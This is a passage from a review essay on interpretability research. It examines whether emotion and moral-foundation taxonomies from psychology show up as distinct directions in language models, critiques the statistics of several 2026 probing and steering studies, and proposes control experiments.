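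She would also run the wrong circuits, such as the Contrast circuit on passages that RST annotators labelled as causes. This serves the same purpose as a shuffled mapping but doesn't require rewriting the prompts. Suppose the right circuit reaches 80% faithfulness. If the wrong ones average 75%, the components that transferred are mostly for choosing an answer. If they average 30%, the circuit is specific to something marked in both PDTB and RST.

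That would still depend on the table that says which labels correspond. To do without it, she could freeze a probe trained on PDTB and test how well its output predicts the labels that RST annotators chose. GDTB is unsuitable for this test because its labels come from RST, but she could use the 385 *Wall Street Journal* articles that Demberg and colleagues compared, which separate teams annotated. She should hold out whole articles and use half of them to learn which RST label usually goes with each probe output.

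The PDTB annotators' labels are the baseline. Suppose that, on implicit passages, someone who knows the PDTB label can guess the RST label correctly half the time. A probe that imitated the PDTB annotators perfectly would also reach about 50%. If the frozen probe reached 60%, it would predict the RST team's choices better than the labels it learned from do. Neither the mapping between the two label sets nor the connectives could explain that improvement, but a surface cue that the RST annotators happened to follow could, so the researcher would have to check the vocabulary of the passages.

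## Emotion: category vectors that arrange themselves along dimensions

Miao and Kan needed a table to translate RST labels into PDTB ones, but researchers who study emotion don't need one. They build a direction for each category, such as anger or joy, and then check whether the directions line up along the dimensions that rival psychologists prefer, usually valence and arousal. If the dimensions appear although nobody used them to build the directions, categories and dimensions may be two descriptions of one structure inside the model. But word choice in the texts could also produce the pattern.

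### From 171 words to two axes

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels each emotion, 12 for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in total. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. Then they averaged over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions.

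The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the directions along which its activations varied most. They removed enough of these directions from every emotion vector to account for half of that variation.

Sofroniew and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance among the emotion vectors, with joy and contentment towards one end and fear and sadness towards the other. The second accounted for 15% and separated states such as outrage from states such as nostalgia. In a 1977 study, people had rated 45 of the 171 emotions for pleasantness and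 arousal. Positions on the first component correlated with the pleasantness ratings at 0.81, and positions on the second with the arousal ratings at 0.66. When they sorted the vectors into ten clusters, they also got recognisable families, such as one with anger, hostility and frustration.

The vectors affect what the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly (a correlation of 0.71) and to avoid those that activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74). They then steered the model with 35 of the vectors, applying each one to half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the steering effect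 had a correlation of 0.85 with the vector's original correlation with preference.

This doesn't show whether the model uses 35 categories or one dimension. "Blissful" and "hostile" are near opposite ends of valence, so adding different amounts of a single valence direction could produce the same pattern. A researcher could check by removing the valence component from each vector and steering with what is left.

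### How stable the arousal axis is

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the geometric analysis on the version of Google's Gemma 2 27B without chat training. Claude wrote a new set of stories to the same design. The first two components accounted for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance and correlated with human valence and arousal at 0.72 and 0.67.

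The valence result was robust to changes in the layer and the list of emotions, but the arousal result wasn't. Arousal's correlation with the second component changed sign several times before layer 27 of 46. When Hollowell recomputed the components from the 45 rated emotions alone, arousal no longer matched the second one. Hollowell therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated.

The arousal correlation also depends on which model wrote the stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports valence correlations of up to 0.83 in a newer Gemma model and 0.76 in Apertus, an open model. The arousal correlation was at most 0.21 in either model with stories written by Apertus, but at least 0.43 in both with stories written by Gemma. This may simply be because Gemma's stories differed more in intensity.

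### What a fit to 27 points guarantees

Principal component analysis receives no information about valence or arousal. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, instead searched for axes that match ratings of the two. For each of the 27 emotions in GoEmotions, they took the average activation at the last token of the comments and subtracted the average for neutral comments. They also asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, from −1 to 1. Then they used ridge regression to find the combination of principal components that best reproduced the ratings:

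β = the weights that minimise ‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖².

Here Z contains the positions of the 27 vectors on the first k components, y contains the 27 ratings minus their mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. They solved this once for valence and once for arousal.

In Llama 3.1-8B, the vectors' positions on the fitted axes correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The first component alone correlated with valence at 0.89, but no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. Results were similar in Qwen3-8B (0.96 for valence and 0.79 for arousal) and Qwen3-14B (0.97 for valence and 0.81 for arousal).

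High correlations are easy to get this way because Sun and colleagues fitted the axes to the same 27 points they scored. Once the mean is subtracted, 26 components are enough to reproduce any 27 ratings exactly, even random numbers, if the penalty is close to zero. Without a penalty, k components explain on average k/26 of the variance in random ratings. Ten components would explain 38%, for a correlation of about 0.62, and 20 would explain 77%, for a correlation of about 0.88. The penalty reduces these figures, so how surprising 0.87 is depends on both k and λ. Shuffling the ratings among the 27 emotions and refitting the axes many times would give a good baseline, showing how often shuffled ratings produce a correlation at least as high.

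Llama's arousal ratings are also lopsided. Only two words, "sadness" and "disappointment", have ratings below zero. An axis that only separated these two from the other 25 would correlate with the ratings at 0.79.

Sun and colleagues show that the 27 vectors form a rough circle on the two axes, much like Russell's circle of feelings. But if the regression fits closely, the vectors' positions on the axes roughly match the ratings, so they will form whatever shape the ratings form. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the regression aligns the axes with the ratings by construction, but note that the method doesn't strictly guarantee a circle.

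They also replaced the model's ratings with people's, and the arousal correlation in Llama rose to 0.95. The axes therefore don't depend on a quirk in how the model rates words, but the fit still used only 27 points.

Sun and colleagues ran a better test on 44,728 English words that people had rated. They kept the axes fixed and measured where the model's activations for each word fell on them. At the best layers, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, which is about 5% of the variance. They suggest that arousal depends on context, which a single word lacks. That is plausible, but if so, evidence for the arousal axis has to come from longer texts.

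In their steering experiment, Sun and colleagues had the model respond to 130 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe someone opening a letter, and a classifier rated the responses for arousal and valence from 1 to 5. Adding the arousal direction raised arousal by up to 0.50 and hardly changed valence. But adding the valence direction also raised arousal, by 0.49, so a rise in arousal isn't specific to the arousal direction. Sun and colleagues point out that people tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant texts as more arousing, which may explain this result.

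### How much comes from the words

Sofroniew and colleagues don't find their geometry surprising and treat it as a sanity check. They expect that a simple embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words themselves, might show similar structure. Research on word meaning supports this expectation. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood found that pleasantness and activity were among the main dimensions on which people rate word meanings. According to Hollowell, later researchers found valence, but not arousal, among the leading components of simple word embeddings.

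Hollowell tested this explanation on Gemma's own word embeddings. The stories and the recipe stayed the same, but the embeddings of the words replaced the activations:

| | Word embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First component and human valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component and human arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Variance on the first two components | 23.1% and 14.5% | 26.7% and 13.4% |
| Similarity of the "afraid" and "scared" vectors (1 = same direction) | 0.96 | 0.99 |

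Hollowell hand-checked 300 of the stories and found that none named its own emotion, so most of this structure must come from other words. Stories about fear, for example, probably mention footsteps and locked doors more often than stories about pride. For the 45 rated emotions, vocabulary alone accounts for 23% of the variance in human valence ratings (0.48²), and layer 31 accounts for 52%.

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) shows a similar pattern in three sizes of Gemma 2, each with and without chat training. Word embeddings gave correlations of 0.48 to 0.51 for valence and 0.12 to 0.18 for arousal, and none of the arousal correlations were distinguishable from chance. The full models reached 0.71 to 0.78 for valence and 0.36 to 0.67 for arousal.

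This comparison also shows how vocabulary can make models look more alike. Hollowell fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to another's using four-fifths of the emotions, then predicted the vectors for the held-out emotions. In every pair of models, the typical prediction was closer to the right emotion's vector than to any of the other 170. Word embeddings did at least as well, with every held-out emotion matched correctly in all 30 pairings. All the models were given the same stories, so the stories' vocabulary could account for the match. The result is therefore not strong evidence that the models share 171 distinct concepts.

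Other experiments show that the vectors respond to more than vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from someone who feels great after taking Tylenol and wants more. Raising the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000 increased the activation of the "terrified" vector in later layers, although no other word changed. Negation also affected activation in later layers. In early layers, an emotion's vector responded about equally to people who said they felt the emotion and people who said they didn't, but by the late layers it barely responded to those who said they didn't.

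In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust argues that similar activations for "sad" and "dreary" are not very interesting by themselves, because people often use the two words together. She is more impressed by the steering experiments. These show that the vectors affect the model's behaviour, but a vector that reflected only word associations might do so too.

### Why two dimensions are not enough

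In Claude, the first two components account for 41% of the variance. Some of the remaining 59% could be noise, but averaging over 1,200 stories per emotion should remove much of it. In Gemma 2 27B, the third component accounts for 11.6%, nearly as much as the second.

Anger and fear are a useful test because they have similar valence and arousal. Llama rated anger −0.67 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and fear −0.70 and 0.80. If the emotion vectors encoded only these two dimensions, anger and fear should be nearly indistinguishable. But in Hollowell's replication they formed separate families, which were among the three that best matched Claude's. Many other boundaries between families were less clear. When Hollowell repeated the clustering from different starting points, the average agreement was 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. A third dimension, such as how much in control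 a person feels, could still separate anger from fear without categories.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to measure how many dimensions emotions occupy. They trained a probe for each pair of GoEmotions categories and used its accuracy as the distance between the two. A two-dimensional map of these distances was V-shaped, with neutral comments near the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the arms. The map matched people's ratings of the emotion words better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral 7B.

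They then calculated the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² ÷ Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along dimension i. If two dimensions shared all the variance equally, the ratio would be 2. Choi and Weber got about 17 for Gemma and 9 to 14 for Mistral. They had 20 emotions for Gemma and 16 for Mistral, so the highest possible ratios were about 19 and 15.

Gemma's 17 emotion dimensions need not all be meaningful. Its probes had an average accuracy above 90% in every layer, so most pairs of emotions were about equally far apart. Any 20 equally distant points spread evenly over 19 dimensions, whatever they represent. Choi and Weber attribute much of the spread to noise and irrelevant variation. They also used only comments that the models had classified correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, which probably favoured comments with obvious emotions.

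### Appraisals and emotions on the same texts

Texts that have both kinds of label allow a more direct comparison of taxonomies. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2025) used 6,800 short descriptions of emotional events. The person in each event had chosen one of 13 emotions and rated 23 appraisals, such as how pleasant the event was and how responsible somebody else was for it.

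Tak and colleagues trained separate probes for emotions and appraisals in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, then compared the probes' weights. Probes for emotions and appraisals that appraisal theory links had similar weights in the early layers, but the similarity fell almost to zero by the last layer. People who report anger usually also say that somebody else was responsible. Probes trained on such closely related labels will have somewhat similar weights even if the model represents the concepts separately.

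Steering gave better evidence. Tak and colleagues took each appraisal's direction and removed the part that the directions for the other 22 appraisals could reproduce. At layer 9, adding the remainder of the direction for another person's responsibility made the model answer "anger" more often, and subtracting it made the model answer "guilt" more often. Both emotions are unpleasant, and the direction no longer contained the part it shared with pleasantness, so valence is unlikely to explain the change. Arousal might explain it, since angry people tend to be more agitated than guilty ones.

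Steering in earlier layers gave results that made no psychological sense, and steering in later layers had no effect. Tak and colleagues caution that in the model, appraisals may only be correlated with emotions, or may even follow from them. They also analyzed only texts for which the model had chosen the same emotion as the writer. Even so, their study is the best evidence so far that models use distinctions between emotions other than valence.

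### Vectors and probes on other texts

If emotion vectors represent more than the texts used to find them, they should also work on texts from other sources. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) used neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions to find an emotion space, then tested it on eight collections of human writing, ranging from tweets to German plays of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

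The average activations for an emotion pointed in similar directions in both kinds of text, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94 across models (1 means the same direction). But probes in this space labelled only 39% to 47% of the human texts correctly, which is above chance but far from reliable. The distances between texts could also change a lot, and in one model about half of the layers were badly distorted. Averages can agree closely while individual texts remain hard to classify, because averaging cancels out the differences between texts.

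Reichman and colleagues interpret the first component as valence, the second as dominance, and the fourth as arousal, based on which emotions fall at each end. The second component has fear and sadness at one end and happiness and surprise at the other, so it could just as well be another version of valence.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that even a probe with good test scores can be uninformative. They wanted to detect what a speaker feels even when the speaker doesn't show it, so they generated dialogues in which an opening passage described a character's emotion. In some dialogues the character expressed the emotion, and in others the character hid it or talked about something else. They trained a single probe on all of these to distinguish 15 emotions, and tested it on the 10% of the data they had held out:

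| What the character does | Accuracy (chance is 7%) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

They then ran this mixed probe on a large collection of natural documents. Even its highest scores were very low, and the passages that received them contained little recognisable emotion. The vectors from the original stories had done much better, scoring highest on passages that illustrated the right emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the mixed probe had learned quirks of its training dialogues. The held-out dialogues would have had the same quirks, so testing on them could not reveal the problem.

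Two sets of vectors can also have the same geometry without being interchangeable. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set for the current speaker's emotions and another for those of the other person in the conversation. The 171 emotions had nearly the same pattern of similarities in both sets, but the two vectors for the same emotion, such as the speaker's anger and the other person's anger, were almost perpendicular. A probe for the speaker's anger would therefore probably fail to detect the other person's, though a researcher who compared only the patterns might conclude that the model has a single representation of anger.

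### Dimensions, categories or word use

The model very likely doesn't represent anger as only a combination of valence and arousal (in this case, unpleasantness and agitation), because its vectors for anger and fear are too different. But emotion categories might still reduce to a longer list of dimensions that includes control or responsibility.

Another possibility is that the geometry reflects word use. This must be true in a broad sense, since models learn about emotions from text, and Barrett would expect people's concepts of emotion to shape what they write. A narrower claim is that the vectors only record which words occur in a story. That explains a good part of the valence result but very little of the arousal result, and it doesn't explain the effects of the Tylenol dose or negation.

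The evidence fits best with a model that represents both dimensions and categories, but this is far from certain. The variance outside the first two components could come from categories, further dimensions, or how Claude happens to write about each word.

A simple experiment could separate these possibilities. Each sentence below implies a different emotion for Ann:

| | Ann did it | Bob did it |
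|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | Ann lied to Bob. (guilt) | Bob lied to Ann. (anger) |
| Pleasant | Ann rescued Bob. (pride) | Bob rescued Ann. (gratitude) |

The researcher gives the model one of these sentences followed by "Ann feels" and measures how strongly the activations at "feels" match a vector for anger. The two sentences in each row contain the same words, so a method that averages word embeddings must give them the same score. If their activations also matched the anger vector equally, that would support the narrow version of the word-use explanation.

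If the scores differ, the researcher can compare the rows. If the model simply adds separate contributions from unpleasantness and from who was responsible, making Bob responsible should change the anger score by the same amount in both rows. For example, the scores might be 2 and 3 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. If the model has a category for anger, the score should rise mainly when Bob lied to Ann. In the extreme case, it would be 3 there and 0 everywhere else, so making Bob responsible would change the score by 3 in the top row and 0 in the bottom. One could call the extra rise in the top row a dimension of blame, but such a dimension would be hard to tell apart from a category for anger.

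She would need many verbs besides "lied" and "rescued", and she would need to check whether the model uses the extra component. To check, she could remove valence, arousal and responsibility from the anger vector and steer with the remainder while the model writes about Ann. If Ann became more likely to confront Bob, but no more likely to apologise to him or run away, the model would be using something specific to anger. If Ann's behaviour didn't change, those three dimensions would probably be enough to explain the anger vector's effect on the model's writing.

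## Morality: steering with one theory and measuring with another

Moral psychologists from rival schools have written their own questionnaires, so a researcher can build a direction from one theory's examples, steer a model with it, and have the model fill in another theory's questionnaire. This kind of test is hard to set up for emotions or discourse. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did it in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, using directions for five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). They argue that their results favour theories that give morality several dimensions over theories that reduce it to harm.

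### Vectors for five foundations

The study covers seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each comes in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions, which makes 14. The vectors come from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence scenes such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini expand the collection to about 200 scenes per foundation, plus about 200 in which somebody breaks a social convention without doing anything immoral. Then, for each layer,

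v(care) = m(care scenes) − m(convention scenes),

where m is the average activation at the last token.

To test the vectors on natural text, they ran Reddit posts through the models, keeping only posts to which annotators had confidently given a single label. They measured how far each post's activations lay along a vector, and compared posts about that foundation with posts that had no moral content:

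separation = W ÷ σ.

W is the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution, and σ is the typical spread within a group. If both groups form bell curves of the same width, the separation is the gap between their averages, measured in standard deviations.

In the seven base models, the 35 separations ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. If the scores follow bell curves, a random post about a foundation would score higher than a random non-moral post about 55% of the time at a separation of 0.16 and about 69% of the time at 0.71, where chance is 50%. The vectors therefore carry over to Reddit, but weakly. These figures are for the best layer, which Yu and colleagues picked using the same posts. In the smaller Llama base model, posts about a foundation scored lower than non-moral ones in a third of the combinations of layer and foundation.

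A single direction for "this is about right and wrong" could separate all five kinds of post from non-moral ones, so the comparisons between foundations are more informative. These comparisons don't produce five clear groups. Loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14 models, with separations of 0.06 to 0.27. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory traditionally pairs it with care. Sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12 models. Yu and colleagues suggest that care and sanctity are fairly distinct in most models, while the other three foundations form a cluster.

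They also broke the vectors down with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of tens of thousands. For each foundation, they took the ten features at each layer whose directions were closest to its vector, and GPT-5.1 described the texts that activated them most. Some descriptions fit well, such as a care feature for graphic accounts of suffering. Others fit poorly, even though human experts checked them. The authority features in one Llama model include one for job titles containing "assistant", and a fairness feature responds to the grading of medical evidence. No feature got a confident loyalty label. The features were chosen for their resemblance to the five vectors, so they aren't independent evidence that there are five foundations.

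### Steering on the theory's own questionnaire

Yu and colleagues next steered each model while it answered a questionnaire based on the same theory, the MFQ-2. The model rates statements from 1 to 5, and its score is the average of the five ratings weighted by the probability it gives to each. The researchers added each vector at seven strengths, from −20% to +20% of the typical size of the activations at that layer, and fitted a straight line to the scores for the matching foundation. A combination of model and foundation passed if the line sloped upwards, explained at least 90% of the variation, and was statistically significant. Of the 70 combinations, 68 passed.

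This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Yu and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest slope among those that passed. Over a short enough range, almost any smooth response looks like a straight line, and about half of those lines slope upwards. A direction unrelated to morality might therefore pass at one layer out of 30. Steering with random directions would show how often this happens, but they don't report trying it. They do show that steering left the models' general abilities mostly intact, with accuracy on exam questions falling by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

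Each vector's score also covers only its own foundation. If the care vector simply made a model choose higher numbers, it would raise the authority score as well as the care score.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, show how much this comparison can matter. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters then answered moral dilemmas, and another model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory. For each theory they calculated

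specificity = score under the theory's own vector − score under its rival's vector.

Suppose the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score from 0.20 to 0.30, and the utilitarian vector raises the same score to 0.29. The Kantian vector seems to work on its own, but its specificity is only 0.01.

When Xu and Sun asked the models to reason as Kantians or utilitarians, the two scores moved apart by 0.75 to 1 point. The vectors moved both scores in much the same way. In every setting of the main experiment, the average specificity was below one-twelfth, the smallest gain Xu and Sun counted as useful. At the higher strength, up to a third of the paired answers were word-for-word identical. The two vectors pointed in almost the same direction, and that direction resembled the one for a request to apply some unnamed ethical theory.

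Vectors built the same way for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone did separate the models' answers, so the method doesn't always fail. The study is small, with 32 test dilemmas, and the two models that scored the answers agreed only weakly on what counts as Kantian. Still, its result is a good reason to doubt that 68 successes out of 70 show that there are five separate controls.

Subtracting one theory's vector from the other's removes what they share. *Where Paths Split* (2026) uses directions for utilitarianism and deontology (the family of rule-based theories that includes Kant's) to control a model's moral reasoning. Xu and Sun found that steering along the difference between their two theories had about a tenth of the effect of asking in words. Stronger steering reached a quarter to four-tenths of the effect of asking before the answers deteriorated.

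### From foundations to Schwartz's values

Yu and colleagues used a difference of this kind for their transfer test:

v = m(care scenes) − m(authority scenes).

They picked the layer at which this vector did most to raise the care score relative to the authority score on the MFQ-2. They then steered the models at that layer during Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire on values and one question about politics, which used a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Steering towards care should increase concern for others and reduce attachment to tradition and conformity.

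| Outcome | Predicted change | Models with that change |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | up | 11 of 14 |
| Benevolence | up | 11 of 14 |
| Self-transcendence | up | 10 of 14 |
| Tradition | down | 11 of 14 |
| Conformity | down | 10 of 14 |
| Conservation | down | 11 of 14 |
| Conservative politics | down | 4 of 14 |

For the six value outcomes, that makes 64 of 84 cells, or 76%. If the cells were independent coin tosses, a result this good would occur less than once in a million tries.

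But the table's cells are far from independent. The self-transcendence score is the average of the universalism and benevolence scores, so its row adds no information. In the smaller instruction-tuned Llama model, for example, the slope was 0.354 for universalism, 0.367 for benevolence and 0.361 for self-transcendence.

Conservation is a similar average in Schwartz's theory, covering tradition, conformity and a third value, security, which Yu and colleagues leave out of their results. If they averaged the three values in the same way, the slope for security can be worked out. In the same Llama model it is

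3 × (−0.515) − (−0.677) − (−1.205) = +0.337,

so security rose when it should have fallen. Repeating the calculation for every model gives the predicted sign in only eight of 14. With security in place of the two averages, the total is 51 of 70, or 73%.

Yu and colleagues express each rating relative to the model's average rating, a standard correction for a tendency to choose high or low numbers. This deals with the weakness in their first steering test, but it also means that when the scores for some values rise, the scores for others have to fall.

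Counting models is safer. Ten of the 14 got most of their six value signs right. A fair coin tossed 14 times lands heads ten or more times about 9% of the time, and even that figure assumes the base and tuned versions of a model are independent. Four models got the signs right for all seven outcomes, while the base version of Mistral got none right.

Many of the shifts are tiny. The strongest steering was 0.2, so a slope of 0.354 means a rise of about 0.07 on a six-point scale. One of the successes, the fall in conservation in a Qwen model, was less than a thousandth of a point.

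Yu and colleagues attribute the failure on politics to the noise in a single question and to training that discourages models from describing their own politics. Such training could explain why three tuned Qwen models didn't move at all, but not why both Llama base models, which hadn't had it, became more conservative when steered towards care.

The vector probably affects answers to Schwartz's questionnaire in some models, especially the Qwen2.5 base models, where all 21 signs were right. However, Yu and colleagues chose this questionnaire because psychologists already knew that its values correlate with the moral foundations. Universalism and benevolence, like care, are largely about other people's welfare, and conformity, like authority, is partly about obeying rules. This is transfer to a related theory, and the result would be much the same if the vector contrasted helping with obeying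 and had nothing to do with moral foundations as such.

Morality-as-cooperation would make a riskier test, because its categories cut across the foundations. Suppose a researcher steers the model with a vector for care minus loyalty and asks how admirable it is to nurse a sick brother, to nurse the sick of one's village, to shield a brother from the police, and to shield one's unit. If the vector follows the foundations, steering should raise the ratings for both kinds of nursing relative to both kinds of shielding. If it instead reflects something about families, which are common in scenes of care, steering should raise the ratings for helping a brother in either way relative to those for helping the village or the unit.

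### Six probes and what they share

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied the same theory with probes, mainly in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers. At every layer, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of six foundations, the usual five plus liberty. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of similar sentences, one moral and one neutral, and tested on eight more pairs. For every foundation, the probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, which means little with so few test items.

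The cosine similarity between the six probes' directions averaged 0.26 in a middle layer. It would be near 1 if the model had only a general detector for moral content, and near 0 if the foundations had nothing in common, so the directions are distinct but share something.

This study has unusually good controls. Reblitz-Richardson built six probes for non-moral concepts, such as tense and formality, in the same way, and their average similarity was only 0.013. But when all the non-moral concepts shared one set of neutral sentences, it rose to 0.53. So directions can look related merely because the researcher subtracted the same thing from each. The same problem could affect the vectors that Yu and colleagues used on the MFQ-2, since they subtracted the same convention scenes from all five.

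Reblitz-Richardson also found that the six directions spread over five dimensions at every layer, but explains that this proves little, because six directions can't fill more than five dimensions once their average is subtracted, and six random ones would also fill five.

The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people into communities, form another. The directions showed no sign of this grouping, but the test was too weak to be conclusive. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

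In a larger version of the model, Reblitz-Richardson also used an algorithm to group the moral sentences by their activations, without using the labels. The groups barely matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A probe can find the foundations in this model, but its activations for moral sentences differ mainly in other ways.

The two studies used different models and methods, but their results agree on some details. In the middle layer that Reblitz-Richardson reports most fully, loyalty and authority were the most similar pair (0.33), and fairness was slightly closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26). The results differ on sanctity, which often clustered with care in Reblitz-Richardson's model but stood apart in most of the 14 models.

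Nobody knows yet what the six directions share. It could be harm, moral wrongness in general, or just the emotional charge of moral sentences, a possibility that Reblitz-Richardson raises but did not test. It could even be goodness of every kind. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate sentences for grammar and for morality. People distinguish the two, but in one Qwen model the ratings correlated at 0.46. That model gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.8 for grammar, on a scale from −10 to 10. Flipping models' activations along a direction for moral value made their grammar ratings more accurate, so the direction had been influencing judgments unrelated to morality.

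### Probes that start from other theories

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) used the ETHICS benchmark, which has separate sets of items for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and common-sense morality. They trained a probe on each set and tested it on the other four. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the deontology probe got 67% of the virtue items right, while the common-sense probe got 51% of the justice items right, which is close to chance. Xu and colleagues argue that the model can't be relying on a single good–bad dimension, because the probes would then transfer equally well between all the sets.

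This doesn't follow, because the sets test different judgments. The common-sense items are about whether an act is wrong, while the virtue items are about whether a word such as "cruel" describes a character, and the right answer can be yes. A perfect detector of good and bad would therefore fail on the virtue items however the model represents morality. Xu and colleagues also report checks that undermine their own probes. Merely rewording the items changed the probes' predictions a good deal, and steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred option A or option B without making its answers more accurate.

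*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) avoided the first problem by asking about each situation twice, once citing a social rule and once mentioning outcomes. Under each wording, the correct answer was "acceptable" half the time. In three models, Shi found one direction for the type of question and another for the verdict, and each gave little information about the other. But on 32 newly written questions, the probe identified the type only 59% of the time, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in five. A simple keyword search got 75%. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to how a moral question is framed, not that they hold a moral theory.

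Moral reasoning often mixes theories. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for this by training probes to predict how much each step of a model's reasoning draws on each of five theories. This is a sensible format for a comparison, although the probes failed to converge at 23 layers of one Qwen model.

### Do separate directions support pluralism?

Yu and colleagues conclude that models divide morality along several distinct dimensions instead of ranking everything on one scale of harm, and that this supports pluralist theories. But they started with five categories. Sorting harmful acts into those at school, at work and online would also produce three different averages and three different vectors, without showing that there are three kinds of wrong.

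The vectors for care and authority could point in different directions even if the model's moral judgments depended only on harm. Suppose activations have three dimensions, for harm, bodies and rank. Care scenes average (1, 2, 0), authority scenes average (1, 0, 2), and convention scenes average (0, 0, 0). The vectors for care and authority then have a cosine similarity of 0.2, close to what Reblitz-Richardson measured, and a probe could easily tell the two kinds of scene apart. But the model's judgment of how wrong an act is might still depend only on the first number, while the other two represent only what the scene is about.

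Defenders of the harm-based theory hold that people condemn both disobedience and cruelty because they perceive a victim, but they never denied that people can tell the two apart. Both theories would therefore predict separate directions. Both would also predict a shared component, which a harm theorist can call harm and a pluralist can call wrongness. Yu and colleagues are more careful elsewhere in the paper, where they say that the geometry does not directly test Moral Foundations Theory as an account of human morality and list the harm-based theory among the frameworks they have not examined.

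### A fair contest

A fair test would start with labels based on both theories. One group of people would sort a set of scenes by moral foundation. Another group, who had never heard of the foundations, would rate how much harm they perceive in each scene and say who suffers it. The harm ratings have to reflect people's own perceptions, because the two theories disagree about whether acts such as burning a holy book in private seem harmless to those who condemn them.

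Each theory should also get the same number of directions, since five directions will nearly always fit better than one. The researcher could compare the five foundations with five kinds of victim, for example a stranger, a relative, a community, an animal and the wrongdoer.

The decisive step is to remove the harm direction and see what happens to the model's judgments. Suppose the model rates how wrong an act is, and the researcher subtracts its rating for a breach of etiquette. The results might be:

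| | Before removal | After, if only harm matters | After, if sanctity matters separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man mocks a stranger. | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A man burns a holy book alone at home. | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

Both theories predict the result in the first row, so only the second row can help us distinguish them. She would then do the reverse: subtract from the sanctity vector its component along the harm direction, and steer with the rest. If only harm matters, the model might write more about temples and dirt, but it shouldn't judge the book burner more harshly.

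Given what Cho and colleagues found about grammar, she would need to repeat both steps with random directions and with directions for unpleasant emotion and for general badness. The harm direction also has to cover more than obvious injuries. If she built it only from scenes of people hitting each other, it might miss harm to a community or a soul. The rating for the burnt book would then persist after she removed the direction, even if the model rated the act as wrong entirely because of its victims.

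A clear result would show how the model makes moral judgments, but not how people make them. A model could learn to treat sanctity as a concern separate from harm even if the writers it learned from all had a victim in mind.

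## Whether the same distinctions recur in other models, languages and brains

A distinction that works under two taxonomies could still be an accident of one model's training. Researchers can check by testing whether it recurs in another learner, such as a second model or a person, often using the same taxonomy. A transfer test instead keeps the model and changes the taxonomy.

### How to compare two models

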